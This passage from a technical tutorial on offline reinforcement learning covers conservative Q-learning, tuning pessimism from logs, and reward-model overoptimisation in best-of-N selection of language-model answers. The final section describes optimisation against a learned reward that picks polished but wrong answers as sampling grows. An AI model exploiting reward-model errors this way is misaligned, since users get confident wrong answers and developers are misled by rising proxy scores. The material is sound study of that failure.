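This is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. In the example it is 7.1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value is no higher than the true value in every logged state if

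$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;g(s)}.$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of records for state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of any reward, and $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on how variable the rewards and transitions are.

The theorem also assumes that the penalty uses the policy whose value the learner is estimating, that every action has a positive logged probability in every logged state, and that the learner can represent every value exactly. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

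The bound applies to the policy's average value in a state, not to the value of every action. In the example, the first action's estimate is 0.009 too high even with unlimited data. Without the raising term, a different theorem gives a lower bound for every action, but the estimate of the policy's average value then falls by 0.081 instead of 0.071.

The condition on $\alpha$ is easier to meet with more records and harder to meet when the learned policy is close to the old one. If the two policies agree exactly in some state, $g(s)$ is zero and no finite $\alpha$ satisfies the condition, because there is no penalty in that state to offset an upward sampling error.

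This theorem is also limited to a fixed policy, but the learned policy changes during training. Another theorem shows that the lower bound still holds if the policy changes slowly enough between updates. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the policy with a learning rate three to ten times smaller than the Q-function's.

When sampling error is negligible, the three-line argument for the LCB rule also applies to CQL and shows that the regret is at most the amount by which CQL underestimates the best policy's value. That amount is $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of $g(s)$ over the states the best policy visits. CQL therefore does well if some excellent policy resembles the old one, but its guarantee is weak if the best policy acts very differently.

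### The four-action log and actions without records

For a single decision, the corrected estimate for "always B" is B's success rate minus $\alpha(1/\beta-1)$, where $\beta$ is B's share of the records. The same formula applies to the other candidates.

| Policy | $1/\beta-1$ | Score at $\alpha=0.0001$ | Score at $\alpha=0.001$ | Score at $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
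| Always B | 10.0 | 0.629 | 0.620 | 0.530 |
| Always C | 990 | 0.701 | −0.190 | −9.10 |
| Always D | undefined | none | none | none |

The best-scoring policy changes from C to B to A as $\alpha$ rises. At the highest $\alpha$, C's score is far below any possible success rate.

The penalties depend on each action's share of the records, not on the number of records. Buckman and colleagues criticised penalties of this type for ignoring how uncertain the values are. The theorem permits an analyst to reduce $\alpha$ as the log grows, but the same $\alpha$ still applies to every action, whether its value is well or poorly known.

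The formula divides by D's behaviour probability, which is zero because D has no records. The Bellman error has no term for D, so D contributes only $\alpha\,\pi\,Q$ to the objective. This term keeps falling as $Q$ falls, so minimising the objective drives D's value towards minus infinity whenever the policy gives D any probability.

Kumar and colleagues assume in the theorem that this case does not occur. In an appendix, they suggest limiting all values to between $-2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if they might not stay bounded. With rewards of at most 1 in absolute value and a discount factor of 0.99, D's value would then drop to −200, although no policy's true value can be below −100.

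A neural network is less predictable because it computes the values of all actions from shared parameters. Records of similar actions can therefore keep D's value up while the penalty lowers it. This matters most when actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints, because the log then rarely contains exactly the same action twice. In either case, D's low value comes from the penalty and is not evidence that D is bad.

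### The original experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL mainly on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets built largely from simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. When a single policy had produced the log, CQL performed about as well as the best earlier methods. Its large gains came on mixed logs. On three robots whose logs combined random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5, while the best other method scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1.

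In two large mazes, where a learner has to combine parts of different logged routes, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored 0. But simple imitation of the logged actions matched CQL on one mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour, and on one set of robot-hand data it scored 56.9 while two versions of CQL scored about 40.

The experiments also used logs from five Atari games. With only 1% of the original records, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the better of two rival methods scored 384. With 10% of the records, CQL had a smaller lead and scored below the better rival on two of the five games.

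To check the lower bound, Kumar and colleagues compared each method's predicted value with the return its policy achieved. Disappointment is the predicted value minus the achieved return, so a negative number means the policy did better than predicted. All three logs came from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour.

| Log | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
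|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

CQL's predictions were too low on all three logs, as expected from the theorem, and the raising term removed most of the unnecessary pessimism on two of them. The ensemble's predictions were far too high, even though the learner took the lowest of 20 estimates. Three logs from one robot are limited evidence about other problems.

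### Where CQL stands now

CQL is now mainly a baseline that newer methods beat. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores for 12 D4RL datasets in which simulated robots walk, run or hop. CQL averages 61.6, and the best conservative method, VIPO, averages 83.6. The next table breaks these averages down by type of log, with three datasets of each type.

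| Source of the log | CQL | VIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 14.0 | 32.0 |
| Medium-quality policy | 62.8 | 93.6 |
| Records from training up to medium quality | 69.5 | 95.1 |
| Medium-quality and expert policies | 100.3 | 113.6 |

The gap is smallest on logs that contain expert behaviour and largest on logs from a mediocre policy, where the learner has to improve most on the logged behaviour. These logs are later versions of the datasets Kumar and colleagues used, so the scores are not directly comparable with their 2020 scores.

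All these scores probably overstate how well the methods would do for someone who has only a log. Ni and colleagues chose their own method's settings by running the resulting policies in the true simulator, and they say this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Pessimism is also not the only way to score well, since their method averages 80.1 without an explicit penalty.

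### Other ways of being pessimistic

An older alternative to CQL restricts the policy instead of the values. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo and colleagues, 2024) describes batch-constrained Q-learning as letting the policy choose only actions from the log. Later methods, including BEAR, relax this rule and allow any policy whose action probabilities stay close enough to the old policy's. Most of these methods need a separate model of the old policy, which is hard to fit if many different people or programs produced the log. They also leave errors in the Q-function. When Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR on a log from an expert hopping robot, the best of several random actions had a higher estimated value than the logged actions, and this difference grew until the policy deteriorated. Under CQL, the logged actions generally had the higher values,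 and the policy did not deteriorate in this way.

Another approach is to penalise model uncertainty. Developers fit several models that predict the reward and next state, train the policy on simulated sequences, and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the models' predictions differ. For example, reward predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from three models have a standard deviation of 0.08, while predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the penalty is one standard deviation, the average prediction of 0.5 is reduced to 0.42 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. More records usually bring the predictions closer together, so the penalty can shrink even for an action that makes up a small share of the log. However, if the models share a systematic error, their predictions will be similar and the error will not be penalised. Errors also compound over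 a simulated sequence, so developers usually keep the sequences short. In the compilation by Ni and colleagues, the early model-based method MOPO averages 70.3 and the newer MOBILE averages 80.0. EDAC, which uses disagreement among Q-functions and has no model of the environment, averages 76.0.

Implicit Q-learning avoids using the values of unseen actions. Instead of taking the maximum over all next actions, it estimates a value near the top of the range for the logged actions. It fits this estimate with a squared error that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Suppose a state has two equally common logged actions, worth 0 and 1. If underestimates count nine times as much, the fitted value is 0.9, close to that of the better action. The optimizer's curse can still affect the choice among logged actions, but arbitrary guesses about unseen ones never enter a target. Shimizu,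 Levine and colleagues (2024) object in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* that the method gives up all generalisation beyond the log, even to actions very similar to logged ones.

### When the penalty is too strong

CQL penalises any increase in an action's probability, even when the log covers that action well. Yeom and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated pendulum. In one case, the logged forces are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the learned policy concentrates on forces near 0. The log has plenty of records of every force the policy uses, so there is little overestimation to prevent. But the policy's probability density at 0 is about eight times the old policy's, so CQL lowers the value there by about $7\alpha$. The values of forces that the policy seldom uses end up too high, and both errors grow with $\alpha$.

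Setting $\alpha$ to zero would fix this case, but not a state where the policy's favourite actions are rare in the log. The proposed remedy, *exclusively penalized Q-learning*, multiplies CQL's correction in each state by the policy's average of

$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{c}{\beta(a\mid s)}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a threshold for sufficient coverage. An action with four times the threshold probability contributes only a quarter of the full penalty, and an action below the threshold contributes all of it. Yeom and colleagues say the threshold should be lower for larger logs, so this method can take account of the number of records, which CQL's formula ignores.

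On the four-action log with $\alpha=0.01$ and $c=0.01$, the unnecessary penalty on "always B" falls from 0.100 to 0.011, so B scores 0.619 and beats A at 0.600. C's share of the records is below the threshold, so it still has the full, excessive penalty and scores −9.10.

Shimizu and colleagues base the penalty on distance instead of frequency, lowering the values only of actions that are far from any action the log contains for that state. The learner trains a second network to reproduce logged actions, and treats an action as far from the data if the network reproduces it poorly. Their reasoning is that neural networks are usually good at filling in values between nearby examples but bad at extrapolating.

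They prove that in *linear* problems, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, some setting of the method gives a lower bound at least as close to the true value as CQL's. A related result bounds the value of every action, up to a small error $\varepsilon$, but it assumes that all estimates near the data are already accurate to within $\varepsilon$. This assumption can fail. In the dose example by Bastani and colleagues, the fitted line was badly wrong at a dose that the log covered, so a penalty based on distance from the data would not have lowered the estimate.

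Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many earlier fixes require a model of the old policy or extra networks, which add new errors and more settings to tune. They keep CQL's penalty and change the target. An ordinary target uses one logged reward and the estimated value of the next state. Theirs averages targets that follow the logged sequence for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. A larger $\lambda$, set between 0 and 1, gives more weight to the longer ones.

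Because the later steps in a logged sequence are the old policy's choices, the resulting values are for a mixture that follows the old policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy with probability $1-\lambda$. CQL's corrections average to zero over the old policy's choices, so the mixture's average shortfall per step is $1-\lambda$ times CQL's shortfall for the learned policy. In the example with reversed probabilities, setting $\lambda=0.5$ reduces the shortfall from 0.071 to 0.036.

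Kim and Oh report that their method consistently outperforms single-step methods on D4RL and is much less sensitive than CQL to the choice of $\alpha$. But its values no longer describe the learned policy alone. At $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture still makes half its choices as the old policy did, so part of the smaller shortfall comes from evaluating a policy that departs less from the log.

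## Setting the amount of pessimism without a live trial

Every pessimistic method has a setting for how cautious it is, such as the number of standard errors in the LCB rule or the weight $\alpha$ in CQL. An engineer with a simulator can train a policy at each setting, run them all and keep the best. A hospital can't run them all on patients, and if it chooses the policy with the highest estimated value instead, the optimizer's curse returns.

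### Why estimated values don't settle it

Suppose an analyst trains CQL on the four-action log at the three values of $\alpha$ tried earlier and compares the best scores. The winner changes from A to B to C as $\alpha$ falls, and the winning score rises each time. With no penalty at all, it is 0.80. Choosing the setting with the highest score therefore means choosing no penalty. The same happens on any log where the penalty $p(\pi)$ is never negative, because

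$$\max_\pi\big[\hat V(\pi)-\alpha\,p(\pi)\big]$$

can't rise as $\alpha$ rises. If she removes the penalty from the scores before comparing the three policies, C still wins, because its raw success rate is the highest. Both comparisons lead back to greedy selection.

Held-out records give an unbiased comparison when each case involves a single decision and the logs cover the policies' actions well. For long sequences of decisions, reweighting is usually too noisy, so analysts fit another Q-function to judge the policies. That Q-function has its own settings, such as network size and training length, which analysts must also choose.

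### The first large test

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated control tasks. The hardest involved steering a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom from camera images. They used three learners:

- Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions.
- Critic regularized regression also imitates them, but gives more weight to those with high estimated values.
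- D4PG picks whatever action has the highest estimated value, with nothing to keep it near the log.

All three fit their Q-functions with the same update. The policies also differed in network size, learning rate and length of training. The experimenters ran every policy in the simulator for 100 episodes to find its true value.

The learners' own estimates were too high on all ten tasks. D4PG overestimated most and behaviour cloning least. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst.

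The experimenters then re-estimated each policy's value with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which keeps the policy fixed and fits a new Q-function to the log. This greatly reduced the overestimation, even though it used the same records as training. For the two imitation-based learners, the rank correlation between the new estimates and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation stayed low and the estimates were still far too high. Ranking policies by their average Bellman error worked poorly.

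Paine and colleagues also measured *regret@5*, the value lost by someone who can run the five top-ranked policies live and keep the best. It was often close to zero for the imitation-based learners. For D4PG, choosing this way was usually better than picking the median policy, but less dependable.

These results are encouraging for choosing among policies that all stay close to the logged data, but less helpful for deciding how close to stay. Comparing D4PG with the other two learners amounts to comparing no pessimism with some, and that comparison failed on the hardest tasks. Fitted Q-evaluation ran with default settings, apart from a check on the number of training steps, and Paine and colleagues describe choosing its settings as an open problem.

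### How much the strength matters

Ni and colleagues added the usual penalty for model disagreement to their unpenalised method, which uses 100 fitted models, and varied the penalty's strength $\lambda$. They scaled the disagreement so that it averaged 1 over the log. The table gives average scores.

| Benchmark | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
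| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the first benchmark, all penalty strengths up to 0.2 do about equally well, but in the mazes even the weakest penalty removes most of the score.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With the right penalty, the score on a log from a mediocre hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and the score on human demonstrations with a robot hand rose from 20.8 to 35.9. The score on a log of random hopping rose from 24.5 to 48.2, but the unpenalised score there had a standard deviation of 28.5 across six runs, so part of that gain may be luck. Each of these three datasets needed a different $\lambda$. Strong penalties lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets and made little difference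 on logs that mixed medium and expert behaviour.

The sweep probably favours the unpenalised method somewhat, because Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset without a penalty and kept those settings when they added the penalty.

Other settings can matter even more than the penalty. By default, the method stops a simulated sequence when disagreement among the models exceeds the highest level found in the log. Lowering that threshold to the 90th percentile, a seemingly more cautious choice, cut the D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 22.5. Shorter sequences contain fewer simulated rewards, so they depend more on the Q-function's estimates of the rewards after the cutoff, and those estimates became far too high.

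### Scores that depend on live tuning

Developers usually tune offline methods in the true simulator, which can raise their scores. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for both the final policy and the best of nine policies saved during training, with the strength of pessimism chosen in the simulator in both cases. Over 12 locomotion datasets, the final policies average 68.4 and the best saved ones 72.0. On one robot-hand dataset, the final policy scores 43.7 and the best saved one 73.9.

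*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that tuned offline algorithms performed substantially better than the same algorithms with their published settings, and that tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. A user who picks the top algorithm on a benchmark but then has to guess its settings may therefore have picked the wrong algorithm.

Applied work has the same difficulty. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, first tuned its method in a simulator of the bus line. It then tried the workflow of Paine and colleagues as a safer alternative, ranking policies by the learner's own average value at the end of training. In the 2020 experiments, such estimates were less accurate than fitted Q-evaluation.

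### Tuning entirely from the log

In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) make the most direct recent attempt to remove live tuning. They object that Paine and colleagues' workflow is not fully offline, because fitted Q-evaluation itself needs tuning, and that the workflow does not flag unreliable estimates.

Their method fits a set of models of the environment as an approximate posterior. The *posterior information loss* measures how far the models' predictions are from the true dynamics and gives an upper bound on regret. The analyst can compute this loss from the log and use it to choose the models' settings. She then runs each candidate policy in many of the models, takes the median return as its estimated value and uses the spread of returns to judge reliability. She chooses the settings whose policy has the highest median return. A second version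 applies the same procedure to other learners, including implicit Q-learning.

Fellows and colleagues report that their value estimates on simulated robots had less than a quarter of the average error of fitted Q-evaluation. Policies tuned this way did about as well as policies tuned with live runs, or better. If these results hold up elsewhere, they are a real advance since 2020. However, choosing the highest median still means choosing the highest estimate, so it avoids the curse only to the extent that the fitted posterior is right. The models may also share errors about actions missing from the log.

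### CQL's automatic weight

Kumar and colleagues offer a version of CQL that adjusts $\alpha$ during training. The analyst sets a limit $\tau$ on the gap between the estimated values of the learned policy's actions and those of the logged actions. The learner raises $\alpha$ while the gap exceeds $\tau$ and lowers $\alpha$ towards zero when the gap is smaller.

For a single decision, $\tau$ is the largest improvement over the old policy that the learner is allowed to predict. The old policy in the four-action log achieved 0.603. If the candidates are the "always" policies and $\tau$ is 0.03, $\alpha$ settles at about 0.00017 and the learner picks C. If $\tau$ is 0.02, $\alpha$ settles at about 0.0007 and the learner picks B.

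This replaces one unknown setting with another, but $\tau$ is easier to think about because it is in units of reward. A company whose past changes rarely gained more than two percentage points has some reason to choose 0.02. However, the limit doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, so it would cut a predicted gain of five points to two even if a million records supported it.

### Ranking by a posterior over values

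An analyst does not need to set a level of caution if she can fully describe her uncertainty about each policy and state the goal of the selection. Yang and colleagues propose a method for this called BayesDICE. For each logged state and action, it estimates $\zeta(s,a)$, which is how often the candidate policy would be in that state and take that action, divided by how often this occurs in the log. The candidate's value per step is the average of $\zeta(s,a)\,r$ over the log, where $r$ is the reward.

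These ratios don't multiply over time. In the earlier example with one state, two actions and a fair coin, a 20-step sequence matching the candidate has a weight of about a million, but $\zeta$ is 2 for the action the candidate takes and 0 for the other. BayesDICE estimates a distribution for the ratios instead of a single figure. Drawing from it repeatedly gives many plausible sets of values for the candidates, and the analyst picks the ranking that does best on average over those draws.

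The best choice depends on its purpose. Suppose she can test two of the policies A, B and C live and will keep the better one. Under the Beta(12, 8) prior, B and A rank highest by posterior mean minus two posterior standard deviations. If the test is accurate, the better of B and A has an expected success rate of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the better of B and C. C's uncertainty helps here because she can drop C if it performs badly.

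Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that ranking by a lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by the mean or an upper bound, and that matching the ranking to its purpose did best. The tasks were small, including a two-armed bandit and a simulated arm that reaches for a target. BayesDICE also treats the candidates' values as independent, although errors from a shared log are often correlated.

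### A shortlist for limited live testing

Many organisations can run a few policies live on a small scale, but not hundreds. Paine and colleagues designed their workflow for this case. The analyst trains policies at many settings, ranks them from the log, and runs only the top few live. The shortlist can include several strengths of pessimism, so the analyst doesn't have to settle on one.

The live test is also noisy, so the winner's result is again too high on average. For five equally good policies, the overstatement is 1.16 standard errors. With 400 users per policy and success rates near 0.6, that is almost three percentage points. But live results measure each policy's own actions, so poor coverage in the old log doesn't affect them.

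*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers learners that can keep improving during the live phase. Using trials to compare policies then leaves fewer for improving one, and the policy that is best at the start may not improve the most. The proposed method starts with candidates from a range of algorithms and settings, then selects among them and trains them within a single budget of live trials.

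A live test exposes people to the policies on the shortlist, so a hospital may accept the test only if it expects every policy to be at least as good as current practice.

### Pessimism relative to the old policy

The LCB rule doesn't ensure that. On the four-action log, with margins of two standard errors, B's lower bound is 0.598 and the old policy's is 0.593, so the rule switches to B. Both bounds would still hold if B were truly worth 0.598 and the old policy 0.603, but the switch would then make things slightly worse. A lower bound on the *difference* between their values avoids this. The estimated gain from B is 0.027 with a standard error of 0.015, so the lower bound on the gain is −0.004. That is below the zero gain from keeping the old policy, so the analyst keeps it.

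Cheng and colleagues apply this idea to sequences of decisions and call it *relative pessimism*. For each candidate $\pi$, the learner looks for a value function $f$ that makes $\pi$ look as bad as possible compared with the logged actions, while still roughly agreeing with the data. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\kappa\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f).$$

Here $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions $\pi$ would take in state $s$, $\mathcal{E}$ is the Bellman error, and the average is over the log. The candidate's score is the first term at the minimising $f$, and the learner picks the policy with the highest score. A smaller $\kappa$ increases pessimism by allowing value functions that fit the data less well.

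The guarantee follows in two steps. First, the candidate's true Q-function has no Bellman error, and with unlimited data its first term equals $(1-\gamma)\big[V(\pi)-V(\beta)\big]$. The candidate's score is a minimum over $f$, so it can't exceed this value, which is the candidate's true gain multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Second, the old policy scores exactly zero whatever $f$ is, because the two averages are then the same. The winning policy therefore scores at least zero, so its true value is at least that of the old policy. This holds for every $\kappa\ge 0$, including $\kappa=0$, where the method imitates the log.

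With a finite log, the guarantee holds to within a sampling error that grows with $\kappa$ and shrinks with the number of records. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent the true Q-functions, can choose the old policy, and solves the optimisation well.

On logs from a hopping robot, the relative method improved on the old policy at nearly every setting except very large $\kappa$. On one log, it worked at every setting from 0.01 to 10, while a version with ordinary pessimism worked only in a narrow band. On a log of mixed quality from a simulated runner, the old policy scored 64.3, the relative method 95.5, and the ordinary version 41.6 at its best setting.

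The robot-hand logs are a serious exception. On all eight that came from human demonstrations or imitations of them, the method did worse than the logged behaviour at every setting, as did every rival method. In the worst case, the demonstrators scored 86.1 and the learned policy scored 0.3. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the learner's policies could not reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour, which would break an assumption of the proof. A hospital's logs also record human decisions, so the hospital should first check that its learner can imitate those decisions well.

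If the check succeeds, Cheng and colleagues suggest starting near $\kappa=0$ and raising it gradually while watching live performance. The early policies should then be about as good as current practice.

### Signs of too little and too much pessimism

If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, no policy can be worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an estimate above this bound is the clearest sign of too little pessimism. Estimates below the bound are still suspicious if they are far above the logged returns. In *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025), the logged episodes had an average return of −1.36, but one algorithm's estimate reached 323.68 at some settings. Estimates from two other algorithms varied little across settings, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14.

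Ni and colleagues recommend watching for overestimation during training. In their failed runs, the estimated values of logged actions were much higher than the returns the policies later achieved. Lowering the discount factor or the learning rate can help. Another warning sign is a large drop in a policy's estimated value when it is re-estimated with fitted Q-evaluation. A small drop is only weak reassurance, as the D4PG results on the humanoid tasks showed.

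A common measure of coverage is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For "always C" it is 10. Li found that it predicts fairly well which logging conditions will produce large errors, but is poor for ranking candidates within one log. When the logging probabilities were themselves poor estimates, a larger effective sample size could even go with larger errors. An analyst can use it to spot the risk in C, but not to set the strength of the penalty.

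Too much pessimism is harder to detect because the log doesn't record the gains a bolder policy would have made. One sign is an estimate far below the worst possible outcome, like the −9.10 that CQL gave "always C" at $\alpha=0.01$. Another is a penalised score far below what the records support for a well-covered policy, as happened with "always B" at the same $\alpha$. The analyst can also train the learner on a quarter of the log, then half, then all of it. If the learned policy stays close to the logged behaviour throughout, even where a well-recorded alternative did better, the penalty is probably overriding the evidence.

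## Selecting language-model answers with a learned reward

Developers can improve a chatbot's answers by generating several for each question and sending the user the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on a fixed set of human judgments. Picking the highest-scoring answer is a form of greedy selection, so the chosen answer's score tends to overstate its quality, and generating more answers makes the overstatement worse.

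### Best-of-N sampling

The situation $x$ is now a user's question or instruction, called a *prompt*, and the action $y$ is a complete answer. The behaviour policy is the original language model, which gives answer $y$ with probability $\beta(y\mid x)$. An answer's support is therefore its probability under the original model. Almost every possible text has a nonzero probability, so few answers are strictly unsupported, but many are so unlikely that nobody will ever draw them.

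The people who supply the judgments see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, people prefer it 73% of the time. Fitting selects the reward model $\hat r$ that makes the recorded judgments most probable. Like any fitted evaluator, it can be accurate for typical answers and badly wrong for rare ones.

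*Best-of-N sampling* draws $N$ answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest $\hat r$. This amounts to a new policy, and the usual measure of its distance from the original model is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\ln(\pi/\beta)$ over the new policy's answers. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, every $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $N$ draws, the density of $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, so if no two answers tie,

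$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $N=16$ and 5.91 at $N=1{,}000$. A reward model that scored answers at random would give the same figures. The divergence therefore measures how strongly developers select, but not whether the selection improves the answers.

### Why more draws can make answers worse

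If each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the shrinkage formula applies again. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that expected true quality then always rises with the score, so drawing more answers increases the disappointment but still improves the one selected, on average.

Quality falls only if some rare answers have much larger errors than this. In a made-up example, 10% of the original model's answers are correct and score 0.9. Another 0.1% are polished but wrong and score 1. The rest are also wrong and score 0.

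| Answers drawn | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first few dozen draws mostly find correct answers. Later draws mainly add chances of drawing the nonsense, which is selected whenever it appears. The developers would see only the middle column, which keeps rising. The reward model also looks accurate on a random sample of answers, where its average squared error is 0.002.

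### The 2022 measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

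The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the gold score's gain over the original model was close to

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-N},\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

The experimenters chose the best-of-N formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula implies that the gain in quality falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which quality peaks. If quality peaked at 16 answers, the answer selected from about 4,200 would be no better than a single draw.

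Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

A KL penalty during reinforcement learning made training stop closer to the original model but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. They also calculate that collecting fresh judgments in $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold score if the constants stay the same between rounds, but they did not test this.

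The study is now four years old. It used another neural network as the ground truth, so it leaves out errors in the human judgments themselves, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

Later work found similar curves in other methods. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on the judgments without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study did not find an explicit law for the number of judgments, which would help a developer decide how many to buy.

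### A selection rule that limits rare answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with two quantities. The first is $\varepsilon^2$, the reward model's average squared error over the original model's answers. The second is a coverage coefficient $C$ for some good policy $\pi^*$, the average of $\pi^*/\beta$ over that policy's answers. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer to which the original model gives probability $p$, then $C=1/p$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N against $\pi^*$ is at most

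$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to $N$ times as likely as in a single draw, including the answers with the largest errors. Even at the best $N$, regret can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves order $\varepsilon$ when coverage is good. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

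Their alternative gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\beta(y\mid x)\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the average score minus $\alpha$ times the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the average of $(\pi/\beta-1)^2$ over the original model's answers. In practice, the developer draws $N$ answers and finds the $\lambda$ that makes their average weight equal to 1. She then goes through answers in random order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

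This rule multiplies an answer's probability by at most $1+1/\alpha$. A KL penalty of the same strength gives weights proportional to $e^{\hat r/\alpha}$, which can multiply an answer's probability by as much as $e^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the two limits are 21 and 485 million. The next table shows the chance of a correct answer under each penalty in the polished-nonsense example.

| $\alpha$ | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
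|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The best KL setting, near 0.11, gives 0.97, so a developer who could tune both penalties perfectly would see little difference between them. The chi-squared penalty mainly helps when tuning is imperfect, because it works over a much wider range of settings. However, at $\alpha=0.0001$ it always returns the nonsense.

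The guarantee, again up to constants, is a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\alpha C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\alpha}.$$

Drawing more answers does not make this worse, and with the right $\alpha$ it matches the best possible rate. But the right $\alpha$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table gives results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on the school mathematics set GSM8K. Best-of-N used 8,192 answers.

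| Reward model (parameters) | Lift in accuracy from best-of-N (%) | Lift from the chi-squared rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
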